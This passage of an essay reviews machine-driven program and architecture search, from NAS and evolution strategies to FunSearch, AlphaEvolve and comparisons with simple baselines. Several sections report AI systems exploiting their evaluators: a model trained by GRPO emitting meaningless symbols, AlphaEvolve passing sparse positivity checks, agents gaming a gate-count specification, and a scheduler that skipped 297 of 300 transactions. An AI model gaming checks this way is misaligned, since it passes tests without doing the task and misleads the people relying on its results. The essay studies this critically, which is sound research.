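These GPUs differ in speed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. ENAS had an error rate of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the 2.65% that Pham and colleagues quote for NASNet. Sharing weights also makes the scores less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that no single architecture can reach its best performance with weights that must also suit all the others.

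The low compute requirement is less impressive as evidence about search, because random search was nearly as good. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) found that random search that stopped training weak candidates early did at least as well as ENAS on two standard benchmarks, and that random search with shared weights did better still. Zoph and colleagues had already found random search only slightly worse than reinforcement learning, which they took as a sign that their search space was well constructed.

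People had filled that space with good networks. Zoph and colleagues chose its 13 operations because they were common in successful human designs, and borrowed the idea of repeated modules from the same place. Their own figures for CIFAR-10 suggest that the search itself added very little:

| Network | Error rate | Error rate with cutout |
|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake, designed by people | 2.86% | 2.56% |
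| NASNet-A, found by search | 2.97% | 2.40% |

NASNet-A and the human design are about the same size. Cutout, a human-invented way of altering training images, improved NASNet-A by 0.57 points. NASNet-A was 0.16 points better than the human design with cutout, but worse without it. The gain on ImageNet was larger, but it is unclear how much of it came from the search rather than from the search space and the training methods. NASNet also depended heavily on a new training technique that its designers developed themselves.

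Good programs are so rare in AutoML-Zero's search space that evolution does far better than random search, though the results are modest. Architecture search produced some of the best image classifiers of its time, but almost any reasonable method finds a good one in the space it searches.

### Evolution strategies for network weights

A search can also leave the architecture alone and look for the weights. Evolution strategies do this without computing gradients. If θ stands for all the weights of a network, each step works as follows:

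1. Make N copies of the network and add different random noise ε_n to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy, and convert the scores to numbers z_n with an average of zero.
3. Move the original weights towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt:

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ z_n ε_n

Here α is the step size. The method needs only the final score of each copy, so it can handle tasks where it is unclear which actions in a long series led to the result. The copies can also run on separate machines with little communication, because each machine can send the seed of its random number generator instead of billions of noise values.

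Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, credit Tim Salimans and colleagues with first applying the method to deep networks, in 2017. It did about as well as reinforcement learning at controlling simulated bodies and playing games, but it needed more trials. Salimans and colleagues used a population of 10,000, and the networks in this and similar work had at most a few million weights. Researchers generally expected the method to fail on much larger networks because, as noted earlier, the number of evaluations needed without gradients can grow in proportion to the number of weights.

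Qiu and colleagues tried it on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and found that a population of only 30 was enough. The task, Countdown, is to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 58 from 2, 6 and 10 (10 × 6 − 2). They compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, and gave every method the same number of attempts at problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved for four of the seven models, along with the average for all seven:

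| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of all seven | 7.7 | 25.6 | 29.1 | 44.1 |

In most cases, evolution strategies matched the final result of reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many attempts. The difference in FLOP is probably larger, because reinforcement learning also trains on each answer and so, by the counts in the first section, uses roughly four times as much compute per attempt. The saving in time may be smaller, because producing text uses a GPU less efficiently than training does.

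Evolution strategies also seemed less prone to evaluator exploits. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight model only for answers of the right length. With little or no penalty for departing from its original behaviour, GRPO sometimes taught the model to output short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never did so, even without a penalty. The proposed explanation is that the method favours weights that still score well after small changes, while an exploit usually works only for a few exact combinations of weights. This is plausible, but the evidence is four runs per setting on one simple task.

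The results do not contradict the mathematical lower bounds, which describe the worst case. The models had already learned language and some arithmetic from gradient training on enormous amounts of text, and nearly all of the ability they showed after the search came from that training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that improving the models may require changes in relatively few directions. A population of 30 would be much less likely to succeed with random initial weights.

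Another possible use is for scores that are awkward to train on with gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to make a model's answers agree with its separate statements about whether it knows the answer. The paper describes this agreement as impossible to optimise directly with standard gradient training, which corrects one output at a time. That is true of ordinary training on examples but not of gradient methods in general, since reinforcement learning can assign a single reward to a pair of outputs.

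### A learning rule discovered by machine

The strongest result in this area comes from Google DeepMind, which used gradients to search for a reinforcement learning rule. Such a rule determines how an agent changes its weights after each stretch of experience. Most existing rules depend on a few human ideas, such as estimating the total future reward from each situation. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to these ideas.

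Five years later, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) presented a rule that did so. The rule is itself a neural network. A population of agents uses it to learn many different games. The system calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected the rewards the agents later earned, then adjusts the rule in the direction that would have increased them. Although the method uses a population, it involves no mutation or selection. Agents must learn for a while before each adjustment, so discovering a rule takes much more compute than using one.

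*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the first version, Disco57, scored 13.86 on a standard set of Atari video games, more than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, and a human tester scores 1 by the usual convention. The discovery process had used these Atari games, so tasks it had not used are a more important test. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three benchmarks built on quite different games. A second version, Disco103, was discovered using a wider range of environments and was stronger.

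This is better evidence than AutoML-Zero that a search can improve on human design, because the comparison was with the best existing rules rather than a simple network. The agents learned to make predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Oh and colleagues found that some were predictions of large rewards and others were predictions of how uncertain the agent would soon be about what to do. But people still chose the games, the rewards and the structure of both the agents and the rule, and they supplied gradient descent, which AutoML-Zero had to discover.

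The DeepMind rule is a large set of numbers, so it is hard to read, whereas the program that AutoML-Zero evolved is a page of instructions that researchers could analyze line by line. People can use the DeepMind rule to train agents without understanding why it works, but then they learn little about design from it.

It is also unclear whether evolution could have found an equally good rule with the same compute. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared the different ways of discovering such rules.

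## Experiments in which a language model proposes the programs

AutoML-Zero used random changes and searched for programs short enough to find that way. FunSearch and the systems that followed it search for longer programs and use a language model to write the changes.

### Why a language model changes the arithmetic

A language model writes a program one token at a time, drawing each token according to its probability of coming next. Suppose that only one program of 200 tokens solves a task, and that the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95 when all the earlier ones are correct. The model then writes that program with probability 0.95^200, or about once in 28,500 programs. A search that picks each token uniformly from 32 symbols needs about 32^200 programs, or 10^301, to find it.

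| Probability of each correct token | Draws for 200 tokens | Draws for 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 (uniform choice) | 10^301 | 10^3,010 |
| 0.90 | 1.4 billion | 3 × 10^91 |
| 0.95 | 28,500 | 4 × 10^44 |
| 0.99 | 7.5 | 540 million |

The number of draws still grows exponentially with the length of the program. At a probability of 0.95 per token, each extra token multiplies it by about 1.05 instead of 32. Because the growth is exponential, modest improvements in the model greatly reduce the number of draws needed for long programs, but no realistic model can write a very long, unfamiliar program correctly in one attempt.

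Selection can help with this. If ten edits of 20 tokens each lead to the 200-token program, and every edit raises the score, then each edit takes about three draws and the whole search takes about 28 draws. A 2,000-token program that needs a hundred such edits takes about 280 draws. These figures assume that every intermediate program scores better than the last, which isn't true on a flat fitness landscape.

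Many programs may solve the same task, which makes the example too pessimistic. But the probabilities are unlikely to be so even, and in this respect the example is too optimistic. A model may assign a probability near one to each of 199 tokens and one in a billion to the token that starts an unfamiliar idea. If the task is to find something nobody has written before, most of the difficulty may lie in a few such tokens.

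The saving depends on the model's pretraining. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates in its supplement that one FunSearch experiment with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, takes about 0.5% of the energy that went into training the model. Training therefore took as much energy as about 200 experiments. It also required a large collection of human-written code, and FLOP counts don't measure the design knowledge in that code.

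### FunSearch

FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", is a system from Google DeepMind. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it mainly on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 3. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n. Mathematicians know the answer only up to n = 6, and for n = 8 there are around 3^1,600 possibilities.

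The user gives FunSearch an evaluator, a first version of the program and usually a skeleton, which is the part of the program that the search can't change. For cap sets, the skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch evolves only the function that assigns priorities, starting from one that gives every list the same priority.

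The database holds the programs in several separate populations, called islands. The search repeats four steps:

1. It picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short programs.
2. It puts both in a prompt, with the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1, and adds the first line of an unwritten version 2.
3. The language model writes version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. If the program crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid output, the system discards it. Otherwise it goes into the database with its score.

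FunSearch periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from the others. This spreads good programs, while the time between resets lets each island develop separately, so one early success can't take over the whole database.

The skeleton makes the space of programs much easier to search than that of ordinary software. Any priority function that runs produces a valid cap set, so nearly every candidate gets a meaningful score.

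FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512. FunSearch also raised the proven lower limit on the capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap sets grow with n, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. It did this by finding a large "admissible set", a recipe for combining small cap sets into bigger ones. The new lower limit is still far below the best upper limit, 2.756.

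Romera-Paredes and colleagues then improved on this result by reading the program. They noticed that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three and handled each group symmetrically. They restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, which made larger problems manageable and let them raise the lower bound further. A list of 512 vectors would have been much harder to learn from than a short program.

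FunSearch also found good rules for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the program must immediately choose a bin for each. On one standard distribution of item sizes, its rules used an average of 0.44% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with about 4% for the two usual rules. All ten runs beat both usual rules.

### What each part of FunSearch contributed

The supplement tests FunSearch with parts removed. The target was an admissible set of 3,003 vectors, and each version had five runs:

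| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island | 0 |
| No evolution (always the original prompt) | 0 |
| No skeleton | 0 |
| StarCoder instead of the usual model, Codey | 0 |
| Random changes instead of a language model | 0 |

With only five runs, the difference between two successes and one or none could be due to chance. The average set sizes are more informative, and they suggest that the skeleton and evolution mattered most.

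The runs that used random changes generated more than 50 million programs, about 20 times as many as the others, and never got closer than 240 vectors to the target. That was still within 8% of it, which surprised the researchers. The skeleton and the evolutionary loop evidently accounted for much of the progress, but the language model was needed for the last part, where new mathematical results are found.

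Random changes also needed more help from people. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried to design random changes that could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Although they already had those programs, they struggled to write down suitable building blocks and kept finding operations they had forgotten to include. A language model comes with a very broad set of building blocks.

A full experiment of this kind generates about two million programs. With StarCoder, it takes two days on 15 A100 chips and five ordinary servers, or 30 GPU-days. That is at most 8 × 10^20 FLOP at the chips' listed speed, roughly 20 times as much as one of the large AutoML-Zero runs.

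In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a review of the FunSearch paper, Davis (2024) calls the excitement about the method unwarranted. He argues that it doesn't look especially promising compared with other uses of AI in mathematics and that its contribution to the subject is not unusually great. This seems fair as a judgement of the mathematics. For research on search, it matters more that a fairly weak language model could contribute to a new result at all when an evaluator discarded its mistakes.

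### How AlphaEvolve differs

AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Programs drawn from the model | millions | thousands |
| Time to score one program | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
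| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | the best available, with a clear benefit |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier programs only | earlier programs, results, instructions and literature |
| Scores | one | several at once |

The user marks the parts of a file that AlphaEvolve may change. Each prompt contains the current program, some other good programs with their scores, and any background the user provides, such as equations or a research paper. AlphaEvolve can also prompt the model to suggest better instructions for itself and evolve these instructions alongside the programs.

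The model usually replies with edits rather than a complete program. Each edit contains a passage of the existing code and its replacement. The model can therefore make a small change to a file of several hundred lines without having to copy the rest correctly. In the 200-token example, it would draw 20 tokens rather than the whole program again.

Two versions of Google's Gemini model write the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is faster and produces most of the candidates, while Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one.

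An evaluator cascade scores each new program in stages. The program first runs on a small or easy test, and moves on to harder ones only if it does well enough. This is important because a full evaluation can take about 100 hours of computing. Fully scoring 5,000 candidates at that rate would take 500,000 hours, or 57 years on one machine. If an early test takes 1% as long and rejects nine candidates out of ten, the total falls to about 55,000 hours. However, the early test may reject a program that would have done well on later ones.

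The database combines islands with MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by features such as complexity and keeps the best in each cell. A mediocre program can therefore survive if it is unlike the others. Using several scores has a similar effect. Novikov and colleagues found that it often improved results even when they cared about only one of the scores, perhaps because it put a wider range of good programs in the prompts.

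On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for an answer instead of one that writes it down directly. Each candidate program gets the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One compute-intensive call to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. This combines the two kinds of search described in the first section, because the model proposes a few well-informed candidates and ordinary code tries an enormous number of uninformed ones.

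Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements are small. For example, in eleven dimensions it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems that led to new discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

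The system also speeds up software in Google's data centres, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that outside companies have begun to use it.

### The 48-multiplication result

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating each 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

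AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that uses gradient descent to search for matrix multiplication methods. Over 15 successive changes, it altered the program's starting values, its optimiser and the quantity it minimises, and added random noise. The evolved search program, which still relied largely on gradient descent, then found the method that uses 48 multiplications. The same approach improved the record for 14 matrix sizes.

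Whether 48 was a new record depends on what one counts. Google DeepMind (2025) describes Strassen's method as the best previously known "in this setting", and Novikov and colleagues say that nobody had improved on it in 56 years. But Shmuel Winograd had already published a method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications. It relies on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

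The last two products depend only on a row of the first matrix or a column of the second, so the algorithm can calculate them once and reuse them. Each of the 16 entries in the answer then needs two multiplications of its own, or 32 in total, and the reusable products need another 16.

Winograd's identity works only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. This is true of numbers but not of matrices, so one can't replace the entries with blocks and apply the method again. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but exclude them for this reason.

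The restriction is reasonable, because repeated use is the main attraction of these methods. Using 48 multiplications at every level takes about n^2.792 multiplications for large matrices, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, that saves about 12%. However, AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so the saving doesn't carry over directly to the real matrices that most software uses. The claim about methods that can be applied repeatedly to complex matrices appears to be sound, but other methods could already multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications.

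### AlphaEvolve without some of its parts

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve and tested the reduced versions on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which concerns how many equal spheres can touch a central one. One version always gave the model the original program instead of evolved ones, so its samples were independent. Another left the background information out of the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they tested three more versions, which respectively used only a small language model, evolved only one function, and left out the evolved instructions. Every version did worse than the full system with the same compute budget.

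This is reasonable evidence that evolution helped on these two tasks, but it is limited because each version had only three runs and the system's developers chose both the tasks and the alternatives. Tests against simpler methods that other researchers have tuned properly are more demanding.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of using AlphaEvolve. It covers 67 problems, including the failures. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it for several. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, probably much less time than writing a specialised search for it would take.

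One suggested reason for searching among programs rather than mathematical objects is that many of the best objects have a short description, while the many mediocre ones where an ordinary search gets stuck often don't. Searching among short programs therefore favours objects with some structure. This preference for simplicity, discussed in the second section, fails when the best object has no simple description. AlphaEvolve can still evolve a search procedure in such cases, but the code is much harder to learn from.

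Georgiev and colleagues tested the effect of parallel computing on a problem about functions that overlap with shifted copies of themselves. Runs with 20 threads beat the previous record much sooner than runs with two, but made more calls to the language model in total, probably because the model can't use the results of one candidate when writing another at the same time. Someone with a small budget can therefore save on calls by using fewer threads and waiting longer.

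On the same problem, they compared a strong model with one that cost 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were of similar length, it was 7 to 15 times cheaper overall. Beating the record cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing the two models sometimes worked better than using only the strong one, perhaps because the cheap one added variety.

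That harder problem concerns Nikodym sets. In a grid of q × q points with a special arithmetic, a Nikodym set is one where every point lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When q is a square, mathematicians could already leave out about q^1.5 points. Without any hint, AlphaEvolve left out a number proportional to q log q. If q is about 10,000, q log q is about 92,000, while q^1.5 is about a million. When Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve that q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how, it immediately left out a number proportional to q^1.5 and eventually matched the known result.

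The hint specified only how good a solution could be, so strictly it contained no design knowledge. It may have shown the model that its current approach was wrong, or prompted it to recall published work containing the construction. Nobody could give this hint for an open problem, because the answer is unknown.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the subject used it, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. Experts also wrote better evaluators. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, scoring by the distances between cylinders led to faster and better results than counting the pairs that touch. A small movement in the right direction improves the distance score, but the count doesn't change until two cylinders meet.

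AlphaEvolve also found ways to exploit its evaluators. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check it only at a limited number of points. If those points are too far apart, a function can pass the check and still be negative between them. Researchers have to look for such gaps, but can close them fairly easily once they find them.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Newer language models may shift this limit, but it fits the arithmetic at the start of this section, in which a combination of familiar steps is much more likely than one very unfamiliar step.

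### Searches with fewer candidates

Later systems mostly try to find good programs with fewer candidates. ShinkaEvolve, by Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, chooses parents more carefully, rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which of several language models to use. It evaluated only 150 programs on a circle-packing problem that AlphaEvolve had also attempted.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that also changes the language model itself. While the method works on a single problem, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring programs more likely. Zoph and Le trained their small controller in a similar way, but TTT-Discover starts with a model that can already write software. In the worked example, this training would be an attempt to raise the 0.95.

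*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) assigns a separate AI agent to run each island for the whole search. The agent can write test cases, measure how its program behaves on them and revise it before submitting it to the official evaluator. It also retains information about its earlier attempts, whereas the model in FunSearch starts afresh with every prompt.

Peng and colleagues also ran a version that differs only in having no experiments, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The tasks were bin packing and scheduling jobs in a workshop, with hidden test cases. They ran each method five times with each of three inexpensive language models, and each run evaluated 90 candidates after the initial program. The version with experiments had the best average result with every model. It also beat OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, which could evaluate up to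 180 candidates.

The agent needs far fewer official evaluations but uses more tokens on each candidate, so whether and how much it saves money depends on the model and the budget. The approach is most useful when an official evaluation is expensive and the agent can run cheap tests that resemble it.

Ninety candidates is also far fewer than the million or so that FunSearch used. Part of this improvement may come from FunSearch's published results rather than from better search, because its paper on bin packing had been public for years before the developers trained these models.

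Computer systems research is another promising area because simulators can often score a design quickly. *Barbarians at the Gate*, by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), used OpenEvolve on problems such as scheduling work across cloud regions and balancing the load between parts of a large neural network. In one case, the evolved algorithm ran five times as fast as the one it replaced. Most of the results improve existing designs rather than introduce new kinds of system, and a gain in a simulator carries over to real machines only if the simulator is accurate.

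### Teams of agents without a fixed loop

Google DeepMind's work on quantum computing departs further from the evolutionary design. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) gave several teams of Gemini 4 agents the same problem without prescribing how each team should work. Some researchers used a single agent that kept improving one program, and others used a hierarchy of agents with separate tasks. The paper contrasts this approach with systems built around a single search loop, including AlphaEvolve.

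The teams share a wiki that holds the best verified program so far, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on promising ideas and dead ends. They also exchange ideas in virtual conferences, held every four hours according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026).

The central features of evolutionary search remain, but a fixed program no longer selects parents and assembles prompts. New teams can start from the best verified program. They change it, combine it with other ideas and keep the versions with lower costs. In one simulation of a light-sensitive molecule, the lead passed between teams eight times, and the final program combined techniques from three of them. This resembles crossover, except that the agents choose which parts to combine and can explain why.

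Ordinary computers can't run these quantum programs at full size, so the usual kind of evaluator is unavailable. The agents must instead prove that each program is correct and how much it costs, and the proof checker Lean verifies every step. Cost here is the number of quantum bits multiplied by the number of T gates, which are expensive operations on an error-corrected machine. The best programs had these costs relative to earlier published methods, some of which Shirobokov and colleagues first improved:

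| Problem | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Arcsine, a common arithmetic step | more than 290-fold |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 11.8-fold |
| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 8.2-fold |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 2.5-fold |

The largest reduction, for arcsine, came almost entirely from fast testing rather than proof. The agents first searched a restricted class of programs that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, which reduced the resources the program needed about 260-fold. Removing the restriction and using proofs saved another 11%. Proof was essential, however, for the three scientific simulations. All of these figures come from Google, and Infobae notes that the company's announcement mentions no independent evaluation.

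Formal proof doesn't eliminate evaluator exploits either. Some agents exploited how the specification counted a certain type of gate, which lowered the official cost without improving the program. The proofs were valid, but the specification was wrong and people had to revise it. Other specifications were stricter than necessary. The one for the light-sensitive molecule requires a program to be correct even for states that can't occur in nature, so the agents couldn't look for a lower-cost program that ignores them.

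## Comparisons of evolutionary search with simpler methods at equal cost

A comparison of AlphaEvolve or ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling must give both methods the same model, problem statement and budget to show whether evolution was necessary. In architecture search, random search did nearly as well as far more elaborate methods, which gives some reason to expect a close result here too.

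### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods, independent sampling and sequential sampling, on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Sequential sampling generates programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt also includes three programs chosen at random from those in the previous batch that ran without errors, along with their scores. The method starts from scratch after ten batches. It never favours high-scoring programs when choosing the three, but because the prompt includes their scores, the model may build on the best of them.

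Each method could spend $20 per problem on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The table gives the results for five problems where a higher number is better, with AlphaEvolve's results for reference:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points (Heilbronn problem) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
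| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five and lost on two, and it beat sequential sampling on three and lost on four.

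Sequential sampling did well in this comparison, but independent sampling was mediocre. The result is still surprising because ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings, some of which Gideoni and colleagues had to adjust before it was competitive. However, their budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so several of the differences may be due to chance. All three methods also did much worse than AlphaEvolve on the sphere problem, probably because AlphaEvolve had a much larger budget and more background information.

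The simple methods also did well outside mathematics, though not always both of them. In six of ten Kaggle data-science competitions, with 24 hours for each, sequential sampling did at least as well as AIDE, a specialised evolutionary system. Independent sampling did so in only two. With 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation problems. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that at least one simple method matched or beat the evolutionary system in every area. This test is fairly lenient because it lets them pick the better of two methods after seeing the results.

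Noisy scores were a problem for every method. In one experiment, the searches looked for ways to combine up to ten calls to a small language model to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Each candidate answered 30 questions three times. The winners of all the searches, including independent sampling, lost more than 10% in accuracy on the next year's questions, while a simple majority vote over several answers lost about 5%. With so few questions, the highest-scoring candidate is often just the luckiest, increasingly so as a search tries more candidates. Retesting the most promising candidates on more questions largely solved the problem.

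### The problem statement and the prompt

Changing the problem statement had a much larger effect than changing the search method. One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform (a description of the function as a mixture of waves) can both stop taking negative values. Smaller bounds are better. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by choosing the coefficients in a sum of four terms. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods also found 0.3521.

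Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With another $20 each, all three methods reached 0.3482. Restating the problem improved the bound about twenty times as much as searching within the old statement had. Restating a problem can also make results worse. When they limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods got stuck at the same total of 2.514.

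People made this improvement, because none of these systems changes the form of the answer or the evaluator that accepts it. They needed to know some of the mathematics, but not which coefficients would work.

Hints in the prompt can also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes the best known total, a suggestion to put larger circles in the middle, and the name of a suitable software library for optimisation. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in three out of three runs with this prompt, and in one out of three with a plain description of the problem. Three runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but a comparison is unfair if only one method gets the hints.

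The same hints lowered the scores of the simple methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to prevent mistakes their system tended to make.

### Equal proposals and equal tokens

Most studies don't compare methods at equal cost in dollars. They give each method the same number of proposals, meaning candidate programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how much this favours evolution. They analysed 600 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, 40 for each combination of three evolutionary systems and five tasks. The systems were OpenEvolve and two newer ones, EvoX and AdaEvolve. Two of the tasks were circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that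 the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The others came from computer systems:

- Cloudcast: sending data to several places over a network at low cost.
- PRISM: assigning work to servers that run language models.
- Transaction scheduling: ordering transactions so that they all finish quickly.

An independent sample used between 4,100 and 6,000 tokens, while an evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000, or 5.7 times as many on average. The prompt for an independent sample contains only the task, but an evolutionary prompt also contains the program to edit and some earlier programs, which tend to grow during a run. The evolutionary systems also sometimes repeat failed calls, and some make extra calls to guide the search. If both methods make the same number of proposals, evolution therefore uses about six times as many tokens. Counting proposals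 can also distort comparisons between evolutionary systems, since AdaEvolve used up to 1.9 times as many tokens per proposal as another system on the same task.

Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 independent samples for each task and compared the best programs at equal numbers of tokens. The table gives evolution's advantage over independent sampling, as a range across the three systems:

| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
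|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% |
| Cloudcast | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling, without exploits | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% |
| PRISM | 0% | 0% |

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations, and independent sampling was slightly ahead in one of those 12. The three large advantages were all on the Heilbronn problem.

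Oved and colleagues found that measuring cost in tokens instead of proposals reduced the average advantage of evolutionary systems only from about 9% to 7%. This supports a more modest claim than their statement that the advantage is often an accounting artifact. Independent sampling was already close behind on most tasks, and more attempts helped it little. Six times as many attempts is about two and a half doublings, and the last doubling improved the best score by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task.

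Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost. Most of the extra tokens in an evolutionary proposal are input tokens, which providers usually charge less for than output tokens, and many charge even less for text repeated from an earlier prompt. The difference in monetary cost is therefore probably less than sixfold.

The comparison may understate what evolution can do with a large token budget. Oved and colleagues stopped the comparison where the independent samples ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs had used. By then, independent sampling had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still getting better, so they regard their margins as lower bounds. However, they let evolution use the best number of parallel runs for each budget, which a user would not know in advance.

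The results also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's advantage at equal tokens was again small on circle packing, at 1 to 7%, and large on the Heilbronn problem, at 17 to 26%. But on the three computer-systems tasks, its average advantage was 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 2% with GPT-5 mini.

### A scheduler that skipped 297 of 300 transactions

Evolution's apparent advantage on transaction scheduling came from AdaEvolve's best program, which scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. That program scored about five times as high as the best program from independent sampling.

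Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, an earlier paper on the same runs, explain how the program passed. It had to order three workloads of 100 transactions each, and its score was

1,000,000 / (1 + total time)

EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction in 227 units of time and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload, took 46 units and scored 21,277. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all of them appeared, much like the sorting test that accepts an empty list.

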